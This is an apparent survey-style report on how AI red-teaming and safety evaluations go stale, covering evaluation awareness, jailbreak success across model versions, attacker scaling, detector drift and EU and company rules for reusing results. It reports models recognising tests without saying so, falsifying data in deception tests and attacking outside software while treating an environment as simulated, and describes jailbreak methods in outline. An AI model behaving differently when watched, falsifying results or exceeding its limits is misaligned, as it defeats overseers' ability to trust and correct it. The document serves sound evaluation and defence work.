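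A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Monitoring only the models' written output would therefore have suggested that the newer model recognised tests less often, when it recognised them more often.

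Open models have internal signs of recognition too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal states of all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. But a difference in internal states need not affect what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes measuring the effect directly with pairs of prompts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they resemble a test. The gap is

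|S₁ − S₂|,

where S₁ and S₂ are the values of a safety measure, such as the refusal rate, in the two versions. If a model refuses 90% of test-like requests and 84% of realistic ones, the gap is 6 percentage points. Researchers should also report which rate was higher, because the formula discards the sign and with it whether the test was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which the awareness models expressed in their reasoning had little effect on their behaviour. A high rate of test recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model is behaving well only for the test.

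Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can recognise tests and deceive people could appear harmless until its release. Apollo faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples across the tests, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

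Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have acted in ways it would avoid in a real one. However, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits, so this behaviour can't be safely dismissed just because a model believed its environment was simulated.

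Simulation matched real use closely for GPT-5.2 but less closely for Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. The original conversations came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to the models rather than the simulation. Astra acted in seriously unwanted ways in 34 tasks and Sol in 73. The reduction was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so expressed awareness probably doesn't explain it, though awareness that the models did not express still could.

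### What replay offers security

Replay is a good way to estimate failures in ordinary use, including misuse that is already common. If users have been sending a known jailbreak to the old model, the sample will include some of those attempts, and the replay will show how often the new model resists them.

Replaying old conversations is much less useful for predicting new attacks. People wrote the jailbreaks in those conversations for the old model. If the new model refuses, the replay ends there, whereas a real attacker would read the refusal and try something else. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates, but those estimates were averages over ordinary traffic and did not measure what a persistent attacker could achieve.

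Like any random sample, a replay can also miss rare attacks. OpenAI does not expect its current method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Forecasting from the highest scores can sometimes extend a test to rarer failures, but only if the sample contains the right kind of request. The ChatGPT study also left out attached files, where an attacker can hide a prompt injection.

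OpenAI therefore describes replay as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement for it. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra took seriously unwanted actions 0.063% of the time. But on a separate set of 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's competitions, OpenAI estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. A company deciding whether Astra can safely read email from strangers would learn little from the 0.063% figure, because it comes from tasks that OpenAI employees set, not from people trying to hijack the agent.

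## How findings hold up over time

Even a test that closely matches today's users and attackers can go out of date. The developer may replace the model or patch the safeguards around it. Either change alters h, which in the notation of the first section records the inputs that make the system fail. Attackers may also find better methods, get stronger tools, or move from one known method to another, which changes the mix of attacks. These changes alter P, the inputs the system receives.

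These causes can cancel out. If a product's attack success rate is the same in two consecutive years, its defences and its attackers may both have improved.

### New versions of a model

A newer model is not always harder to attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. All three faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, and a scoring model picks the most promising ones to develop further. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once without seeing any response. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

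| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only responses | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only responses | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, had the highest combined attack success rate. Compared with Fable 5, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but that of persuasion on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. A company that used Fable 5's results to decide where Fable 5.1 needed extra protection would have missed its largest new weakness.

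The size of the change is uncertain because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, with a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised both success rates by about the same factor, whereas persuasion rose far more than tree search. But persuasion depends on a single piece of writing, while tree search can recover from a bad first attempt, so an attacker that writes better could easily improve persuasion more. Franco also states that the gap in tree search disappears when only responses count, but the study's figures are 9.74% and 12.07%.

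A second, more convincing argument is that a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, so the drop on child-safety requests suggests that the model itself changed. The drop does not show how much of the rise in persuasion was due to the model. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show this, but Franco has not done so.

The scoring model for tree search also changed. The judges saw only the responses the scorer flagged, so any success it missed went uncounted. They confirmed 94% of the flagged responses from Fable 5.1 and 60% from Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only clear successes and missed more of the less obvious ones, which would make Fable 5.1's tree-search rate too low. Or Fable 5.1's harmful answers may have been more blatant. The persuasion tests used the same scorer throughout.

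Fable 5 also returned an empty response to almost half of the attempts. If empty responses are excluded, the combined rates become about 6.3% for Opus 4.8, 4.9% for Fable 5 and 10.7% for Fable 5.1. The order stays the same, but Fable 5.1's rate falls from 3.0 times Fable 5's to 2.2 times. Under tree search, the exclusion almost eliminates Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. The original rates are more relevant for estimating risk to the public, because an empty response gives an attacker nothing. The recalculated rates are also not directly comparable, because each model responded to a different set of attempts.

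The choice of judges also had a large effect. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and reported tree-search success rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. With five judges, the rates were 8.5% and 5.0%. A reader who missed the change in judges would think both models had become safer. Fable 5 was the safest of the three models however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes were enough.

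FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* controls the attacks better by running the same 1,500 static attacks on older and newer models, in two rounds two weeks apart. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains, such as biology or cybersecurity. Ten expert-designed attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. The researchers found no universal attacks on Opus 4.8 or its successor Fable 5, or on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

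Grok also became less secure in a separate monthly ranking. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the most capable model its developer had entered but had the lowest security score in the ranking, at 45.20 compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3.

### Patches and old attacks

A developer can also change a product's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then described a technique that got it to write code that exploits software flaws, and a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend the model for 18 days. F5 Labs reports that the model returned on 1 July with a retrained safety classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier resists other techniques.

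The first version of Franco's study appeared in mid-June, before the patch, and FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after it, so the two studies tested different systems under the name "Claude Fable 5". Their methods also differed. Franco counted individual successes and let the attacker adapt, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks and counted only those that worked on most requests. The patch therefore may not be why Franco found hundreds of harmful answers and FAR.AI found no universal attack.

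Several studies have found that old attacks work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success generally fell with each newer release, most clearly within a model family. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) first tested its attacks in May 2026, then repeated them on GPT-5.6 Sol after telling developers about the problem. Four older attacks no longer succeeded on a set of 50 requests. The paper's own attack was much less effective than before but still sometimes worked. The model had changed and its safeguards may have changed too, so the rerun can't show which change stopped the older attacks. Some of those attacks never reached the model, which suggests that a filter was at least partly responsible.

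Developers can train and filter against any public attack, so these declines mainly measure how well developers have responded to known attacks. In Franco's tests, six well-known ways of disguising a request succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, far less often than tree search. A model that resists an old list of prompts may still be vulnerable to new prompts based on the same ideas. FAR.AI rewrote public attacks before using them because it expected providers to have patched the exact wording.

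A single refusal after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked, because a model's responses to the same attack vary. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), the same model gave ten responses to each prompt, and for nearly one in five prompts, those responses received both the lowest and the highest possible harm scores.

Developers cannot patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that users can switch off any separate monitoring and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. A jailbreak found on an open model's weights will therefore keep working on those weights in the same configuration, even if the developer's next model resists it.

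### Better attackers

A system that never changes can still become easier to break as attackers improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how an attacker's ability affects its success. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four methods on 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. For each pair, they used the success rate of the best method.

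More capable attackers were more successful. The rank correlation between an attacker's average success and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was above 0.84. Success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion.

Panfilov and colleagues then modelled success as a function of the capability gap. If a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions, the gap is

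δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)).

For the median target, the success rate s followed

log(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

Suppose a company deploys a model that scores 0.80. The formula predicts that an attacker scoring 0.62, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study, will succeed on 9% of requests. If somebody later releases an open model that also scores 0.80, an attacker using it should succeed on 31%, even though the company's model has not changed since it passed its test. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

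The formula describes a typical target, and some models differ widely from it. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted. The researchers attribute this to the models' safety training and excluded them from the fit. MMLU-Pro scores also would not reflect the added skill of an attacker trained specifically to write jailbreaks.

AISI found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between target models in a public competition with human attackers. Panfilov and colleagues' formula explained much more of the variation, but their targets ranged from very small models to leading ones. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a more capable model being safer, although more capable attackers are a danger to any model.

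An attacker's success depends on skill as well as tools. FAR.AI built attacks by combining elements from one shared collection, either at random or on the advice of an experienced red-teamer. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. Expert guidance therefore raised the success rate by a factor of about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini.

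Published defences face a similar problem, because their designers usually test them against the attacks known at the time. In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks had defeated twelve published defences. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. Their formula treats a human as an attacker with a fixed test score, but people learn from each success and can use automated tools. So the forecast is more plausible for a person working alone with today's methods than for a well-equipped team.

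### A changing mix of attacks

The best evidence on changes in the mix of attacks comes from a jailbreak detector that Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. Their dataset contained about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The increase must have come from the inputs, because the detector was fixed and no target model was involved.

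A detector's miss rate can rise over time even if nobody invents new attacks. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of one family of attacks and 20% of another. If all attacks come from the first family, it misses 0.2% overall. If the second family grows to 27% of attacks, the detector misses about 5.5% overall. In the real data, people were also inventing new jailbreaks during the year, so the rise reflects both new attacks and changes in the popularity of old ones.

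To simulate what people might have used, Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, ten a day, from a set of 76 on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Half of the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes and half those gaining votes fastest. Most of the rest of the jailbreaks came from online forums. The data may therefore show when jailbreaks became popular more accurately than how often people sent them to a chatbot. The 5.5% comes from a single training run. Across ten runs, the average miss rate over the nine months was 4.2%, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

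Retraining the detector every week recovered almost all of the loss, cutting the average miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining on the detector's own decisions worked as well as retraining on correct labels, so it did not need new human labels. The attacks changed slowly enough that each week's detector could still recognise nearly all of the next week's attacks.

This method depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When Piet and colleagues used only one week of it instead of a month, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining raised the detection rate from 95.5% to 97.3%, while monthly retraining raised it only to 95.6%. Retraining on correct labels still reached 99.8%, so the shortfall came from errors in the detector's own labels.

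Retraining also did not prepare the detector for a sudden change. Piet and colleagues tried two families of automated attack that were absent from the data, and the continually retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks. A second method, which replaces the harmful request in a suspicious message with ten others and checks whether a model complies with those too, caught 51% and 79%. It works on unfamiliar attacks because it tests their effect instead of their wording.

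The study covers people who copied general-purpose jailbreaks by hand and did not know about the detector. Its figures are not a good estimate of how quickly a detector loses accuracy today, when attackers can use AI models to write and revise attacks.

### The effort needed to break safeguards

Some testers measure how much work an attack takes, because a success rate is uninformative when attackers eventually break every system. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. In one comparison, finding such a jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert about 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement between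 model generations.

The comparison shows that at least one developer had made its safeguards much harder to break, but it covers only two systems, too few to establish a trend. The time needed to break safeguards can also differ about tenfold between developers at a single date. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives examples of current models that took about 30 minutes and about 5 hours. The time also varies with the type of request. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

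The two times also measure different kinds of work. According to Davies, the team broke the first system with a public attack it already knew, while AISI had to develop a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes for the first system therefore leave out the time somebody else spent inventing the attack, which exaggerates the improvement. But AISI's experts had probably become more skilled by the second test, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Davies calls the time to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and expects attacks to become more sophisticated. AISI's list of red-team posts up to November 2026 includes no title that mentions a repeat of the comparison.

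The dollar cost of an attack is easier to measure consistently than the expert time it takes. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a minimum of about $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could repeat the measurement on each new model with the same software. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

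### Separating the four causes

The evidence on how findings hold up over time is limited. The dated jailbreaks cover ten months of 2023, and most of them come from a simulation. AISI's comparison of effort has only two data points. Franco changed the attacking model between rounds, and FAR.AI's two rounds were only two weeks apart. None of these studies followed the same system with the same attacks and judges for even a year.

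A better study would keep part of the test fixed while the rest changed. The table shows four series of tests that could run every month.

| Test | What stays fixed | What a change would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished set of old attacks on the current product | Attacks and requests | A new model or new safeguards |
| The same attacks with external filters off | Attacks and requests, with no filters | A new model |
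| The newest attacks on a stored copy of an open model | Model, settings and requests | Better attackers |
| A stored detector or system on a labelled sample of recent attacks | Detector or system | A new mix of attacks, including new ones |

The old attacks have to stay unpublished, or developers could train against them. Every series should use the same judges, and a researcher who replaces a judge should rescore the old responses with the new one. Researchers should also run each request several times, so that they don't mistake an unreliable attack for one that a patch has blocked.

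Testing old and new systems against both old and new attackers would show whether improvements in systems and attackers were cancelling each other out.

| | First-year attackers | Second-year attackers |
|---|---|---|
| First-year system | 10% | 30% |
| Second-year system | 3% | 10% |

The new system is about three times as hard to attack, and the new attackers are about three times as successful. A developer that tested only its current product against current attackers would find a 10% attack success rate in both years and might conclude that nothing had changed.

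Researchers can separate a change in the mix of attacks from a change in how well each attack works by recording results for each family. If w is a family's share of attacks and r is its success rate, the overall rate is Σwr. With w′ and r′ as the later values, the change in the overall rate is

Σ(w′ − w)r + Σw′(r′ − r).

The first sum is the effect of the new attack mix, and the second is the effect of changes in success rates within families. Suppose one family makes up 80% of attacks and succeeds 2% of the time, while another makes up 20% and succeeds 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 5.6%. A year later, each family makes up half of the attacks, and their success rates have fallen to 1% and 15%. The overall rate has risen to 8.0%, even though the system now resists both families better. The new mix added 5.4 percentage points, and the improved resistance subtracted 3.0.

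Such a study would need about 1,500 independent requests at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 5% to 3%. It would also need help from the developers of closed models, because outsiders can keep a copy of an open model but can't go back to a closed one after its provider has changed or withdrawn it.

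## When an old evaluation can stand in for a new one

A developer that changes a model or product can rely on its earlier security results, rerun some of the tests, or start again. The right choice depends on which parts of the original test the change affects. Suppose a company replaces the model inside its email assistant but keeps the software that stops the assistant from sending files to strangers. A test showing that this software blocks every forbidden call is still good evidence, because the software works the same way whichever model makes the call. But the company must remeasure how often prompt injections get the model to attempt such calls, because the old rate was measured on the old model. If the company also lets the assistant make payments, neither result covers the new risk, and the company needs a new threat model and new tests.

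Most companies have no outside rules for deciding when an old evaluation can stand in for a new one. Developers of the most advanced models have some rules to follow, in an EU code of practice and in their own safety policies.

### The EU's rules on similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model, a developer has to identify and analyse "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if not. Under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers need not repeat parts of a model's previous assessments "that are still appropriate".

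They can do less still if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it, or it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
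- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from differences too small to matter.
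- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it does not have to bring in independent evaluators, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of the report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updates due every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

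*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on these rules, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them.

Relying on an old evaluation is reasonable when the risk depends mainly on capability, because a model that knows less about weapons can't give better help with them. It is less convincing when the reference model is acceptable only because of its safeguards. The benchmarks measure capability, not resistance to attack, and the condition on safeguards covers only differences the developer knows about. A developer who ran only capability benchmarks would miss a fall in refusals like the one Kadadekar found in some compressed models. Developers should therefore also run a short attack test before claiming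 that two models are similarly safe.

Small differences could also add up if each new model were compared only with the one before it. Ten increases that were each too small to matter could together make a large one. Comparing every new model with the last fully assessed one would avoid this.

### What triggers a new assessment

Companies' policies set further triggers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the company's models. The table compares its triggers with the Code's.

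| Event | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models |
| Release of a more capable model | Full assessment before release | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| New training, tools or uses for an existing model | New assessment if the change materially undermines the case for safety | No separate analysis unless capability rises significantly |
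| Change in safeguards | New assessment if the change materially undermines the case for safety | Company tracks noteworthy changes and generally reports them in the next Risk Report |
| Serious incident or near miss | New assessment if it materially undermines the case for safety, even if it involved a similar model | No separate trigger |
| Evidence that old tests were misleading | New assessment if it materially undermines the case for safety | No separate trigger |

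Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed.

Anthropic's triggers for a separate analysis of a public model depend on capability, so an update that was no more capable but much easier to jailbreak would not need one. Franco's results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggest that resistance to jailbreaks can fall from one version to the next. The next Risk Report would cover the update, and the policy also commits Anthropic to continual red teaming and bug bounties, so the weakness might still be noticed.

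Both sets of rules rely on words such as "materially" and "significantly", which the developer interprets. The Code limits this freedom by requiring developers to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for safety. For example, a developer could commit to a new assessment if anyone finds a universal jailbreak in less than an hour. That commitment would make it harder for the developer to decide later that such a jailbreak didn't matter.

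Anthropic's policy also allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment. Another is an alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale, which is a good reason not to rely on earlier models alone.

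### Regression tests

Rerunning old tests takes the least effort when software does it automatically. In regression testing, a standard practice in software engineering, developers turn each fault they find into an automated test and run it on every new version. A security team can do the same with red-team findings by saving the attack, the request, the settings and the rule for judging success. If a saved attack works on the new version, the team knows the weakness is still there or has come back.

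A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model's responses vary between runs. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, an evaluation needs 29 independent runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

The developer may also have blocked the attack's particular wording without fixing the weakness behind it. Kaur distinguishes "behavioral safety", where a model refuses particular phrasings, from "structural safety", which holds however someone phrases the request. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model behaves across variants, and how much better it resists known attacks than new families of attack.

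Suppose 50 saved attacks all worked on the old version of a model, and 40 of 50 reworded attacks did too. After an update, none of the saved attacks work, but 30 of the reworded ones still do. Testing only the saved attacks would suggest a complete fix, even though the number of successful reworded attacks has fallen by only a quarter.

Reworded attacks are a useful check only if the developer has not trained on them, so it should keep some variants of each finding out of training and write new ones from time to time.

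### How a safety case handles differences

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper follows guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, in which a developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, tests them and combines the evidence into an argument.

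A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The delay then goes into a model of risk. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the novice's chances of success after a given time without and with the safeguards. Suppose that 30 requests would take ten days at three a day, and that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. The novice then needs 70 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after ten. The developer combines these chances with estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do.

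Keeping these inputs separate helps a developer decide what to reuse. Changing the filters affects E, so the developer has to repeat the red-team test but can keep its estimate of how many people will try. A more capable model affects p_pre, so the developer needs new capability tests and probably a new red-team test.

The argument also covers ways the test could differ from deployment. It needs evidence that the requests are representative, that the red team is at least as skilled and well equipped as real attackers, that the model doesn't behave differently when tested, and that the safeguards don't look stronger in the test than they will be in use.

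The one difference Clymer and colleagues identify in the safeguards is how often the developer patches them. In deployment, the hypothetical developer retrains the model and filters on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A novice with a working jailbreak would benefit from only a few answers before the next patch, because carrying out the plan takes most of their time. A red-teamer could get through the whole list of requests in the same period, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. During the test, the developer therefore patches them after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

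The paper calls this change conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the test will overstate the protection. An attacker who collected 12 useful answers in a day and acted on them later would get four times as many as the test allows between patches. Because the paper states this assumption, a developer can check whether it still holds before reusing the result.

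A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main results. Clymer and colleagues consider one such test enough for a given set of identity checks, so later evaluations can reuse its result. This seems too generous, because fake identities could become cheaper while the checks stay the same.

Most of the other evidence must be constantly renewed. The red team continues testing after release, and the developer has a month to respond if the forecast risk approaches the limit. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that take days to carry out, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

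### What others need to know to reuse a result

Kaur's template for reporting null results has 22 fields, including the category of harm, the attack procedure, the exact counts, the dependence between trials and the claim the result supports. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

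The template has no separate fields for configuration, judge or date, although a success rate depends on all three. Some of its other fields apply only to tests without failures. The table adapts the template to the example from the first section, in which a jailbreak succeeded on 30 of 100 requests. The added details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Help with fraud, requested by an ordinary user |
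| Target | Exact model version, default settings listed in full, filters on |
| Attack | One known jailbreak method, not adapted to the target |
| Counts | 30 successes on 100 requests, one response to each |
| Dependence | 20 templates with five requests each, correlation 0.1 |
| 95% interval | 21% to 40%, or about 19% to 41% allowing for the templates |
| Judge | Named model and instructions, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on this target |
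| Date | Day of the test and version of the filters |
| Reworded attacks | 22 successes on 100 requests |
| Unseen attack family | 41 successes on 100 requests |

With these details, another team can correct the rate for the judge's errors:

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%.

They can also see that the result says little about the most dangerous attacks, since an unseen family did better than the known one.

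The results for individual requests are also useful, because the same totals can be stronger or weaker evidence of an improvement. Suppose the developer updates the model, and 24 of the same 100 requests now succeed, down from 30. If six requests stopped working and none started, an imbalance that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If ten stopped and four started, the figure is 18%, so the evidence of an improvement is much weaker.

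Under the Code, a developer's report to the AI Office must describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what the test looked like but too few to check the judge's accuracy. If the judge mislabels one response in five, there is a 33% chance that none of the five samples contains an error.

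### The case against heavier requirements

A known weakness may stay open during testing. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, while the developer in the safety case patches its safeguards daily. If every patch required a full assessment, users would wait weeks for each fix. The Code avoids this by requiring a new assessment only when a change materially undermines the case for safety. Automated regression tests suit daily patches better than full assessments do.

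Frequent deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because staff needed longer to bring out the model's full capabilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The company had an interest in a looser rule, but the problem is real because a rushed red team is likely to find less, and readers may not be able to tell its null result from a thorough team's.

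Evaluations can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that those built on too many pessimistic assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

Automation may reduce the cost of repeating adversarial tests. Anthropic says in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it has met its goal of building a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. The comparison covered only Anthropic's biological weapons filters, and the company made the assessment itself.

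Kaur argues that better reporting would take developers little extra work because they already have the data. That is true of counts, settings and dates, but testing reworded attacks, unseen families and a reference model with a known flaw requires new experiments. It would be reasonable to expect every report to include the counts, settings and dates, but to expect the additional tests only when a high-stakes release depends on the result.

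Some details, such as a list of attacks that still work, would also help anyone who wants to misuse the model. The Code lets developers remove sensitive details from public summaries, but they must give the AI Office the full report, except where national security law requires redactions. It also bars developers from delaying publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

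Most of the table above could be public, because counts, intervals and judge error rates are of little use to an attacker. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the attacks themselves in test sets under controlled access, so that outsiders can rerun them on a new version without publishing them.
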